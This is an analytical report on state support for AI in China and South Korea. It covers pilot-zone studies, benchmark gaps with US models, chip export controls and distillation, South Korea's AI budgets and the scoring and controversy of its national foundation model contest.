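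Pilot status also overlapped with other policies. The industry ministry began naming its own AI "application" zones in May 2019, and *Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance* finds that these increased innovation only in cities along the Yangtze River Economic Belt. Li and Sun (2026), in *Future Industrial Policy and Artificial Intelligence Development*, credit local plans for future industries with advancing AI in Chinese cities between 2009 and 2023. Liu, Li and Jia (2025) credit a scheme to put public services online with encouraging AI start-ups. Many large cities joined several of these programmes, so researchers may be crediting different programmes with some of the same growth. When Lin allowed for an earlier programme of big-data zones, the main coefficient fell by almost a quarter, from 0.389 to 0.301.

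The studies also differ on where pilot status helped. Liu and Ma (2024) find that it made companies more productive in major cities but had no clear effect in smaller ones, whereas Lin finds a larger effect on AI technology in the smaller cities. Both could be right, since they measured different things, but a ministry choosing the next pilot city could reach opposite conclusions depending on which study it used.

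### One policy with many benefits

Researchers have credited the pilot zones with a range of benefits. *Artificial Intelligence and Enterprise Green Innovation* (2025) finds more environmental innovation, and *Enterprise AI applications and stock price crash risk* finds that share prices were less likely to crash. Peng and Cai (2026), in *Artificial intelligence policy and urban resilience*, report that cities' resilience rose by 0.038 on an index. Ji, Liu and Ma (2026), in *How artificial intelligence empowers the strengthening, optimization, and expansion*, study whether companies made fuller use of their factories under the same policy.

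Some of these findings are probably false positives. If researchers run 20 independent tests on outcomes the policy did not affect, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Journals also tend to publish positive results, so studies that found no effect are harder to find.

However, chance alone is unlikely to explain so many positive results. More likely, strong cities were improving faster than others in many ways at once, which would make almost any good outcome look like a benefit of pilot status. AI may have caused some of these improvements, since it is useful in many industries. But several of the studies treat pilot status as a stand-in for AI, when that status also brought subsidies and official attention. A city could become more resilient because its government had more money, even if its companies used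 no more AI than before.

Even a correct estimate of the effect on pilot cities could overstate the effect on China as a whole, because pilot cities may attract firms from their neighbours. Each move from a comparison city widens the measured gap by two firms, since the pilot city gains one and the comparison city loses one.

### From counting products to judging models

All three bodies of research rely on counts of software registrations, patents, new firms or words in annual reports. A small attendance system and a major advance in recognition software each add one to a firm's software total. A developer that spends a year training one powerful language model might register one product, while a less capable firm registers ten versions of a security system.

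Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman checked the quality of the software in several ways. Firms with more software had higher market values, and the effect of police data remained when they counted only major releases. Data-rich contracts also led to more software that recognises faces in video, which is harder than recognising them in photographs. These results suggest that firms gained real technical ability. A more direct test would compare the error rates of each firm's algorithms on the same set of faces before and after its contract. Even a large improvement in face recognition might not help the same firm build a language model, which learns mainly from text.

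Patent counts also leave out the methods that firms keep secret. The number of new firms is an even weaker measure of model capability. Cai and colleagues find that small firms account for all of the increase in company formation after ChatGPT, and they study AI as a way to make starting a business cheaper. A two-person company that uses someone else's chatbot to write its advertisements counts as a new firm but does not make any model more capable.

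## How much do China's leading AI models owe to the state?

Benchmark scores measure AI capability more directly than counts of products or patents, and by that standard Chinese developers have done well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the leading models on 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, was the world's best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

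Moonshot and most of its Chinese rivals are private companies. The state has helped them in some ways and held them back in others.

### The gap since 2023

From 2023 to the end of 2025, American companies made every model at the frontier on Epoch AI's capability index. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were an average of four months behind closed ones between January and late May 2026. The two figures compare different groups, but the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the gap between Chinese models and the frontier has probably narrowed.

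The gap between open and closed models may not have narrowed by much. In June 2026, Dborin (2026) calculated in *Prediction* that the gap on the main index of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, had been shrinking since mid-2024 and would reach zero on 3 December if the trend continued. The forecast was partly a joke. When Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, the average gap had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's comparison, which uses another index from the same firm, still showed a gap of three months.

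Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using a single set of tests for both old and new models. Once the best models get nearly everything right on an old test, it can no longer measure their progress, and the models behind them appear to catch up. Models can also become much more useful while their lag behind the best models stays the same. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. This is probably an exaggeration, but they fairly contrast R1 with Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which can handle many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue.

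The gap is wider in hacking. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent when British and American government institutes tested it in July 2026, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. One benchmark in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking. Most of these comparisons cover only publicly available models. American companies may have had stronger ones in private, so the true gap could be longer.

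### What the state supplied

Education is probably the state's largest contribution. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the US Congress that as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022. Most of them presumably studied at public universities. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Epoch AI lists the university as joint developer of GLM-4.6, a model from September 2025. Chinese spending on universities long predates the 2017 plan. It also benefits foreign companies, because many Chinese graduates work in American laboratories. The spending may therefore have advanced the world's most capable models as well as helping China catch up.

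Chinese AI companies also have a large home market with little foreign competition. Singer and Sheehan note that China's technology companies could expand quickly because regulation and censorship shielded them from major Western competitors. This protection costs the state no money. The protection probably matters less for language models, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China anyway.

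Cheap electricity does little to reduce the cost of computing. Renting one of Nvidia's B300 GPUs cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the GPU and its share of the cooling use two kilowatts, power at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour costs 20 cents an hour, or less than 3 percent of the rent. Halving the price of electricity would save a little over 1 percent. Ample supply matters more than a low price, because a data centre cannot open without a power connection. Chinese developers need a lot of power because Huawei's large AI systems use more energy than American ones for the same work.

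Compute vouchers are too small to pay for a leading model. At the October price, a $200,000 voucher, near the top of the usual range, would rent three B300s for a year. Even Zhejiang's maximum of about $1.1 million would rent only 16. Older chips would be cheaper, but a start-up would still need many vouchers to match the roughly $15 million that Motif's computing cost in South Korea. Vouchers are better suited to speeding up adoption and building regional AI industries, the purposes FPRI describes.

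State investment is harder to dismiss. In 2024 state-owned investors supplied 82 percent of the new money going into Chinese venture capital funds, according to ChinaTalk, so a start-up that raised money that year would often have raised it from investors backed by the state. State-backed funds have also bought stakes in Zhipu directly.

But the state dominated venture capital partly because it had driven other investors away. In 2018 regulators restricted the wealth-management products that had been the largest domestic source of private funding. In 2021 they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and began an investigation that forced the ride-hailing company Didi off the New York Stock Exchange. Foreign investors' share of deal value also fell, from 54.8 percent in 2018 to about 20 percent in 2023, largely because of tension between China and the United States. If a state fund replaced an investor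 whom the state had driven away, its money added less to total investment than the amount suggests.

Government purchases came too late to explain the first successes. Singer and Sheehan report that, after DeepSeek released R1, Chinese leaders encouraged local governments to use AI in critical infrastructure. Sales to these governments could help pay for later models, but R1 is free to download, so a city can use it without paying DeepSeek.

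### Private money and borrowed methods

DeepSeek is the best-known reason to doubt that the state deserves credit for China's leading AI models. High-Flyer, a private hedge fund, paid for the work that led to R1, and Singer and Sheehan write that R1's success seemingly surprised China's leaders. Their apparent surprise is good evidence that no official planned R1, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek had no public support, because universities and the power grid can help a company that officials haven't noticed.

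Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, pay for their models mainly out of their own revenue. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. That is over six times the 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) in the national AI fund that two ministries set up in January 2025. Alibaba was also a large early investor in Moonshot.

Chinese developers have also achieved a lot with little compute. DeepSeek's R1 scored about the same as xAI's Grok 3, which appeared a month later. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train R1, while xAI used nearly 90 times as many for Grok 3.

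Good engineering explains part of this. Chinese developers rely heavily on "mixture-of-experts" designs, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text, so a very large model needs relatively little computing power to run. Google researchers had published an influential version of the idea in 2017. DeepSeek then developed a less computationally demanding form of attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the others, and Zhipu and other Chinese laboratories adopted it. These companies publish many of their methods, so each has benefited from the others' research. As private companies, they had their own reasons to share it, though economists usually recommend that governments pay for research with such spillovers.

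Chinese developers have also used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Chan told Congress that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had documented large distillation campaigns, and that Anthropic attributed some to Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). If he meant Fable 5, which came out about five weeks before K3, its answers could have shaped only the last stage of K3's training.

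A recent delay suggests that distillation contributed to Chinese progress, though American companies and officials have an interest in presenting that progress as theft. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that it was late partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 instead, and says that a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match others with two to three trillion. Chan concludes that distillation can improve a model only so far and does not fully explain Chinese progress. To the extent that distillation helped, Chinese models owe something to the American companies that paid to train the original models.

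The state's contribution to the leading models has therefore been mostly indirect. Companies like DeepSeek would hardly exist without Chinese universities, but most of them would probably have released similar models at about the same time without the vouchers and state funds. Zhipu may be an exception.

### Idle data centres and a useful bubble

Chinese governments have wasted much of their support. ChinaTalk counts more than 500 proposals for data centres in 2023 and 2024. Many centres have stood idle or run at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and more than 100 projects have since collapsed. At those rates, an hour of useful computing costs 3.3 to 5 times as much as it would at full capacity, though the real difference is somewhat smaller because no data centre is ever completely full. Because China cannot buy enough advanced chips, the greater harm may be that Moonshot and DeepSeek cannot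 use the idle ones. *Full Stack* (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND, cites the inefficient allocation of AI chips as an example of waste in China's policy.

The five-year plan for 2026–2030 is meant to prevent more of this. According to DiPippo and colleagues, the plan makes a "unified national market" a core objective, with standard rules on procurement and competition in every province. Planners hope this will curb the subsidy races between local governments. The NDRC has also made it harder to get approval for a new data centre. But central control may suppress useful local experiments, and central planners could repeat the mistake on a larger scale with their own 2 trillion yuan computing network.

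In ChinaTalk, Leia Wang argues that much of what looks like waste in Chinese industrial policy is how the policy works. After ChatGPT appeared, so many companies rushed into language models that China had at least 130 by mid-2023. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called this "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". But the competition cut the price of using Chinese models by more than 90 percent, and the models became popular abroad. In March 2026 they accounted for about 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

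Wang compares this with China's electric-car industry. About 500 ventures started between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 closed after the government began to withdraw subsidies. A price war left the surviving carmakers with very low costs, and in 2025 BYD, a much older company, overtook Tesla as the largest seller of battery-electric cars. On this view, a government can use a bubble to build an industry at investors' expense.

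Wang's argument is stronger for adoption than for capability. Low prices help a technology spread, but if 130 companies compete for scarce chips, each can train only a smaller model. Better algorithms have also made AI cheaper outside China, so the price war does not explain all of the 90 percent fall in prices. Wang also chose electric cars as an example knowing that they had succeeded. It is unclear whether officials want a bubble, since the Politburo has started a campaign against ruinous competition. Wang replies that officials will probably not enforce it strictly, because overcapacity helps them spread AI through the economy.

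One advantage of duplication was that nobody had to pick the winners early. When the science ministry named its first four AI champions in 2017, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu did not yet exist.

### Money or chips

More state money can speed up Chinese AI only if developers are short of something it can buy. Two American studies from mid-2025 differ on whether they are. Chan and colleagues judged that industrial policy would probably speed up China's progress, particularly through research, talent, subsidised compute and applications, although private companies drove most of the growth. They expected China to remain at least a close second to the United States, but thought American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment had created a shortage that even massive state support would struggle to overcome.

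Singer and Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, said that R1 had put Chinese models "squarely at the global frontier", but that a weak economy threatened the funding needed for further success. They also thought the 2022 chip controls had done little harm.

Later evidence mostly supports RAND. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind the best American models when DeepSeek released it, so "close second" is the better description. Epoch AI's scores for late 2025 are also consistent with a shortage of compute. Four leading Chinese models released between July and December all scored about 145, while the best American score rose from 147 to 154. But this pause could have had other causes, and Chinese models clearly advanced again in 2026.

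A new American rule provides a more direct test. Nvidia may not sell its best chips to Chinese companies, but until recently those companies could rent them in other countries. In early November 2026, Moonshot was looking for chips to rent in Europe, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). Since 19 November, the US Commerce Department has required a licence for large rentals of this kind. Moonshot then gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At October's price for a B300, $150 million would have rented about 2,200 GPUs for a year. Moonshot had evidently found the money, so another $150 million from the state would not have saved the deal.

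Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If that interval depends only on compute, at least half of Moonshot's compute is abroad.

Slower releases would also leave Moonshot further behind on average. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters became public on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later. A company that releases a model every six months is, on average, three months further behind than on release day. If it releases one a year, the average is six months, though smaller updates would reduce that. The new rule could also delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 until 2027.

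Smuggling is one way around the controls, but probably on a small scale. Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). In November Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At the usual eight GPUs per server, the 32 servers would contain 256, little more than a tenth of the number the Indonesian deal could have paid for.

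The planned national computing network could put idle chips to use, but it would help little with the largest training runs. The state can do more by helping China make better chips. In 2024 the national chip fund received 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in its third round. Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the country's AI chips in 2025, Chan reports, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 percent of the market before 2023. Huawei planned to make 750,000 units of its latest AI chip in 2026. Each Chinese chip is still much weaker than Nvidia's best, so Huawei links hundreds of them into a single system.

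The main difficulty is producing enough chips. Export controls prevent the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Chinese manufacturers such as SMIC therefore have to use older machines and print the finest layers in several steps, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of each good one. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the advanced machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

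Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run, because they pushed officials and companies to build their own supply chain. If so, the state could contribute much more to Chinese models in the 2030s than it has so far. Until then, even well-funded Chinese developers will depend on the chips they can get and how well their engineers use them.

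## What has South Korea's AI funding produced?

South Korea's government planned to spend nearly five times as much on AI in 2027 as in 2025. The best-known result so far is a group of language models, one of which ranked tenth in the world in August 2026. It is hard to tell which of these models would exist without the money, because the science ministry chose companies that already looked promising.

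### Budgets since AlphaGo

After the AlphaGo match in 2016, President Park Geun-hye pledged about $860 million for AI by 2020, or roughly $170 million a year. In 2027 the science ministry alone will spend 9.4 trillion won, about $7 billion, around 40 times as much. Inflation and a looser definition of AI explain some of the increase. The money pledged in 2016 probably contributed little directly to today's Korean models, because they rely on the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It may have helped indirectly by paying to train some of the people who now build them.

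Funding for research as a whole has been less steady. President Yoon Suk-yeol's government cut the national research budget from 31.1 trillion won in 2023 to 26.5 trillion in 2024, a fall of about 15 percent, partly by moving some programmes to other headings. President Lee Jae Myung's government then raised research spending by 19.9 percent in 2026, compared with an average annual increase of 7.2 percent over two decades (정, 2026, *내년 정부 R&D 예산 39조5000억, 올해보다 11.2%↑*). It will rise by another 11 percent in 2027, to 39.4 trillion won (정, 2026, *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정*).

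If the budget had grown by 7.2 percent every year from 2023, it would have reached about 41 trillion won in 2027. Two unusually large increases have brought it roughly to that level, but researchers lost a good deal of money in the intervening years.

AI spending has grown much faster. Lee's government proposed 10.1 trillion won for AI in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure, and then proposed another large increase for 2027.

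### The 2027 budget

The cabinet approved the 2027 proposal on 1 September 2026, but reports seem to differ on how much AI funding it includes. *South Korea eyes sharp boost in AI, future-tech funding* (Yoo, 2026) put the increase at 67 percent, while *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (Financial News, 2026) reported support of 21.3 trillion won, more than twice the 10.1 trillion proposed for 2026.

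The smaller increase is the right one for AI. The science ministry's share, 9.42 trillion won, made up 57 percent of the government's AI budget, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The total was therefore about

9.42 / 0.57 ≈ 16.5 trillion won,

or 64 percent more than 10.1 trillion. A rise of exactly 67 percent would imply a 2026 budget of 9.9 trillion, so the two figures nearly agree.

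The 21.3 trillion won also covers three "megaprojects" in semiconductors, data centres and physical AI (AI that controls robots and other machines). Financial News lists 2.6 trillion won for a new semiconductor account and nearly 1.8 trillion in total for power grids, water supplies and industrial land. Together these account for about 4.4 trillion of the 4.8 trillion difference. Another 1.5 trillion is for a chip cluster in the country's southwest, but some of that may come from the semiconductor account. Power lines and chip factories may well help AI companies eventually, but they would be useful even without an AI programme.

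The science ministry proposed to divide its own AI money as follows.

| Purpose | Trillion won |
|---|---|
| Leading AI models and technology | 5.59 |
| AI services and their use | 1.86 |
| An "inclusive AI society", including university programmes | 1.17 |
| The three megaprojects | 0.80 |
| Total | 9.42 |

The national research budget for 2027 includes 4.0 trillion won for AI, so only about a quarter of South Korea's 16.5 trillion won AI budget officially counts as research. The rest presumably goes to chip purchases, shareholdings, public services and help for companies that want to use AI. The studies that found high returns to public research are therefore a poor guide to what most of this money will achieve.

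Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions, as 박 (2026) reports in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*. The main dispute was over the Future Fund, through which the government wants to spend the extra tax revenue from the chip boom. The opposition People Power Party wanted to repay government debt instead, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). The parties agreed to create the fund but cut its planned spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion.

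The science ministry's AI budget remained at 9.4 trillion won, including about 4.6 trillion for a new frontier model, according to *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* (박, 2026). The ministry's budget also includes 8.3 trillion won from the Future Fund for new industries and for training scientists and AI specialists. If memory-chip prices fall, future governments may struggle to maintain spending on this scale.

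### A contest for a national model

The national foundation model project is the best test of the funding so far, because it had a stated goal and some published results. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. When the science ministry launched the project in June 2025, it wanted South Korean models to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models.

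The ministry began with five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI, and planned to eliminate some at each stage until two remained. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI. It then changed its rules to admit another team, a change many people in the industry considered unfair. It chose Motif in February.

The ministry provided each team with about 768 Nvidia B200 GPUs in the first half of 2026 and promised each remaining team about 1,000 for the second half. The official estimate of 40 billion won per team for six months works out to about 9,000 won (a little under $7) per GPU per hour, close to the market price of a somewhat better chip that autumn.

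At the same price, 768 GPUs for five months would cost about 26 billion won, or $19 million. That is more than the $17 million Motif had raised from all its investors. LG and SK Telecom belong to two of South Korea's largest business groups and could have paid this themselves.

The contest is a small part of the country's AI spending. GPU rent for four teams in the first half of 2026 and three in the second comes to roughly 240 billion won, or 2.4 percent of the 10.1 trillion won proposed for AI that year. The project's success or failure is therefore little evidence of whether the rest of the budget was well spent.

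### The August scores

In August 2026 the ministry dropped Motif and kept LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, although Motif had the best score on the contest's main international benchmark. The ministry scored the companies out of 100 points, divided into three parts, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026).

| Part | Maximum | Average of the four teams | Gap between best and worst |
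|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

A different team came first in each part. The ministry didn't publish each team's scores, but Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif had done somewhat worse than the others on usability and practical application.

Each part of the evaluation could affect the ranking only if teams scored differently on it. Scores differed most on user ratings, although these were worth the fewest points. The ratings came partly from 185 members of the public, whom the ministry selected at random from about 1,400 applicants and checked for conflicts of interest. The public's ratings were worth 10 points, and Ryu said they did not change which team was eliminated (안).

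The benchmark part combined the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, worth 25 points, with a test from the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body, worth 15. The index summarises a model's results on a range of tasks. Motif scored 47 on it and LG scored 31. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif formally objected that the ministry's formula had shrunk this 16-point lead to about four points.

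A four-point gap is to be expected if the ministry treated the index as a score out of 100 and divided it by four. The world's best models score well below 100, so this method leaves much of the scale unused and narrows the gaps between teams. The ministry could instead have given the best team all 25 points and the others a proportional share.

| Team | Model | Index score | Points as a mark out of 100 | Points relative to the best contestant |
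|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Motif 3 | 47 | 11.8 | 25.0 |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | 9.3 | 19.7 |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 8.8 | 18.6 |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 7.8 | 16.5 |

With the second formula, Motif would have led LG by 8.5 points on the index. The best and worst teams were 7.4 points apart on expert and user ratings combined, so LG could have finished ahead only by doing much better on the NIA's test. The choice of formula may therefore have decided the result. But the second formula would exaggerate small differences between teams that were all doing badly. Measuring each model against the world's best would have made more sense, given the project's 95 percent goal.

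The NIA's test seems to have been too easy to separate the teams. Under the first formula, the teams averaged 9.4 points for the index, so their average on the NIA's test was about 13 out of 15. LG must also have scored at least as high as Motif on that test, because Motif's lead over LG on the index already equals the gap between the best and worst teams' total benchmark scores.

### Motif's objection

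Motif said it did not want to overturn the decision. It asked the ministry to publish detailed scores, explain the experts' reasoning and say whether users knew which company had made each model. The last request was reasonable, because people may prefer a model from a company they know, such as SK Telecom, to an equally good one from a start-up.

The ministry replied that it had agreed the criteria with the companies and announced them. It said it had raised the weight of usability in the experts' scores from 10 points to 15 because the project was meant to produce models that people would use as well as ones that performed well. It had withheld individual scores to avoid harming the companies. A team had also been accused of tuning its model to the benchmark. Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, so officials ignored the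 allegation.

The ministry also credited the winners with advantages that had little to do with the quality of their models. It praised SK Telecom for large commercial deployments and Upstage for its connection with the internet portal Daum. Practical use is a legitimate aim, and a model that does well on tests can still be awkward to use. But an established company can reach millions of customers with a mediocre model more easily than a 30-person start-up can with a better one. KT's decision to sell access to Motif 3 suggests that at least one large company found it usable.

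The ministry promised a final decision on the objection within 15 days. Motif stayed out, and at the end of September the contest still had the same three teams. According to Nam, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon conceded in August that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards".

### How close the models came

Motif 3's score of 47 placed it tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. Kan and colleagues considered it the best open model from outside China, which suggests that the American models ahead of it were closed.

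Motif 3 scored 47, so it would have met the 95 percent goal only if the world's best model scored no more than 49 (47/0.95 ≈ 49.5). That is unlikely, because nine models scored higher than Motif 3. The three teams that the ministry kept were certainly far from the goal, since Upstage reached only 79 percent of Motif's score, SK Telecom 74 percent and LG 66 percent.

A percentage of an index score is also an odd way to define success. If the best model gets 98 percent of an easy test right and a Korean model gets 94, the Korean model has met the goal. On a harder test, the same two models might score 60 and 30. How hard the goal is to reach therefore depends on which test the ministry chooses, and it gets harder when testers replace old questions. A lag in months, like the one Raschka uses for Chinese models, would be easier to interpret.

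Ryu said that the gap between the Korean teams and the world's best models had narrowed since the first stage. This is encouraging, but it covers only about seven months, and developers who are behind usually gain from methods that others publish. All four models made Epoch AI's list of notable AI models. South Korea had no model near the top of the rankings a few years earlier, so it is catching up, even though the project missed its goal.

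### A second, larger project

The government now plans to start a separate frontier AI project in March 2027. Reports put the public contribution at 4.6, 4.7 or 5 trillion won. The main items, 3.85 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 0.8 trillion for training data, add up to 4.65 trillion, so 4.6 and 4.7 are probably the same sum rounded differently. The money is part of the science ministry's 9.4 trillion won AI budget, according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026).

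The 0.8 trillion won is meant to pay for about 1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of high-quality data. That is 0.8 won per token, or roughly 100,000 won for a typical book. The total is about 13 times what the government spent on data in the contest's first round. Whether this is a good price depends on how much of the data is unavailable to foreign developers. Korean text that anyone can copy from the internet would do little to distinguish a Korean model from foreign ones.

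Officials first considered giving the frontier project to the contest's two winners. *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026) reports that Bae told parliament they changed their minds because each company would have received at least 10,000 GPUs instead of about 1,000, which might have looked like favouritism. The ministry will choose participants through a new open call and buy shares instead of giving grants. The open call may help with favouritism, but buying shares does little to address it, since one group of companies could still receive most of the chips. The better reason for buying shares is that taxpayers would get part of any profit.

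The ministry also requires private companies to contribute. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, described the plan as 5 trillion won from the government and 11 trillion from private investors, and worried that officials would pressure companies to invest. If they did, companies might take the money from their own AI projects. South Korea would then get one larger training run instead of several smaller ones, and its total spending on AI would rise by much less than 16 trillion won. Pooling the money could still be worthwhile if, as the contestants believe, only a very large run can produce a competitive model.

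The aim has become less clear as the budget has grown. The first project aimed for 95 percent of the best models' performance with about 1,000 GPUs per team. The second will have ten times as many GPUs, and better ones, but officials have described its target both as matching the world's frontier models and as competing with the leading Chinese open models. Competing with the Chinese models is a more modest goal than the first project's, and probably a more realistic one.

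### Doubts about the plan

The contest will continue alongside the frontier project. Officials now expect to choose the two winners in February 2027 instead of by the end of 2026, as they had planned, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). Each winner can then join the frontier project or adapt its own model to particular industries.

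Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the country needs both the frontier project and the contest. If the frontier project succeeds, he argues, companies and public bodies will use its model instead of the contest winners'. Bae replies that many industries need a model that is cheap, fast, secure and specialised, not the largest one available. He is probably right about what many companies need, but a company that wants a specialised model can also adapt an open Chinese one or Motif 3, so this does not show that the state should keep paying for two more general-purpose models.

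Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the ministry to define the frontier project's goal and timetable, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". He also warns against paying twice for the same datasets. Timing matters because, if the new chips arrive late in 2027 and training takes several months, the model will compete with the models American and Chinese companies release in 2028.

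Officials have defended the change by pointing to how quickly AI advanced after the contest began. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, answered that American and Chinese AI was already advancing in 2025 and that the country lacked a strategy. His criticism is fair when applied to the 95 percent goal, since training runs had long been growing several-fold a year, but less fair when applied to the contest itself. Funding five small projects in 2025 gave officials information about which teams were capable, and a single project worth trillions of won would have been riskier then.

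Critics quoted by 서 say that the contest spread GPUs across too many teams early on and took too long to reach a final choice. According to Nam, Ryu admitted that elimination left a stigma on the losing companies, but he considered this unavoidable because the government had too few chips to support everyone generously.

The planning of the frontier project has also drawn criticism. On 2 July 2026 the science ministry said it had decided nothing about a reported plan for 5 trillion won and 10,000 GPUs, and called the report premature (이데일리 (2026), in *과기부 “5조원·GPU 1만개는 너무 앞선 얘기…프론티어 AI 위해 선택과 집중 필요”*). Two months later the cabinet approved a budget with almost exactly those figures. In October Bae told parliament that he had proposed the project himself, and that officials had not finished the minutes of some meetings about it (서 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*). He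 offered to let lawmakers inspect an early draft of the budget request but not keep a copy. Poor records will make it harder to judge later whether officials had good reasons for the project's size.

Some people in industry and universities think the government is neglecting demand. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, said the state should be the first customer for Korean AI companies (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). He fears that public bodies will crowd out private firms if they develop their own chatbots. The government's 250 billion won plan to offer free AI chatbots to the whole population avoids part of this problem, because Kakao, SK Telecom and KT will run the service. But it could still take customers from start-ups that are not involved.

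Ko also wants the ministry to announce early how it will allocate GPUs and to reserve some for universities and small companies. About half of the GPUs the government had allocated were idle in September, so better allocation might help researchers sooner than buying more chips. Kim Kee-eung, who directs a national AI research centre, worries that the government will spend too little on fundamental technology while it tries to catch up. His concern fits the economic case for public funding.

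### Learning without a comparison group

Nobody knows how the South Korean teams would have done without the contest, and there are too few of them to learn much from statistics. Their histories suggest that the contest's effect varied. LG presented its EXAONE 4.0 model in July 2025, only a month after the project's launch, so it could clearly build language models without the contest's GPUs. Public support probably helped LG and SK Telecom build larger models or build them earlier, while it may have determined whether Motif could train a model of this size at all.

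Comparing the winners with the teams dropped in January would be misleading, because the ministry dropped those teams for reasons that could also affect their later progress. Naver, one of those teams, has many GPUs of its own, so it still had computing power after losing the ministry's support.

Motif's elimination offers a better comparison because the August scores were close, which makes Motif a narrow loser like those in Howell's study of American energy grants. Motif now does not have the 1,000 GPUs that each of its three rivals received. If it keeps its lead, the ministry's GPUs may matter less than officials think, at least for a company that has already proved itself. If it falls behind, that would be some evidence that they matter.

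But one company is a very small sample, and Motif started well ahead on the benchmark. Nvidia's planned investment could also replace the lost support, and the state's GPUs may have helped attract that investment.

Another approach is to compare South Korean developers with similar ones abroad. If the Korean teams' lag behind the frontier fell by four months during the project, while that of comparable foreign developers fell by three, the comparison would suggest that the project saved only one month. Dborin calculated that the average gap between open and closed models stayed at just under five months, which gives a rough idea of what other followers achieved. If the Korean gap really narrowed while that one did not, the project probably helped. However, teams that start far behind can often improve quickly by copying known methods, and many of the foreign developers also receive state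 support.

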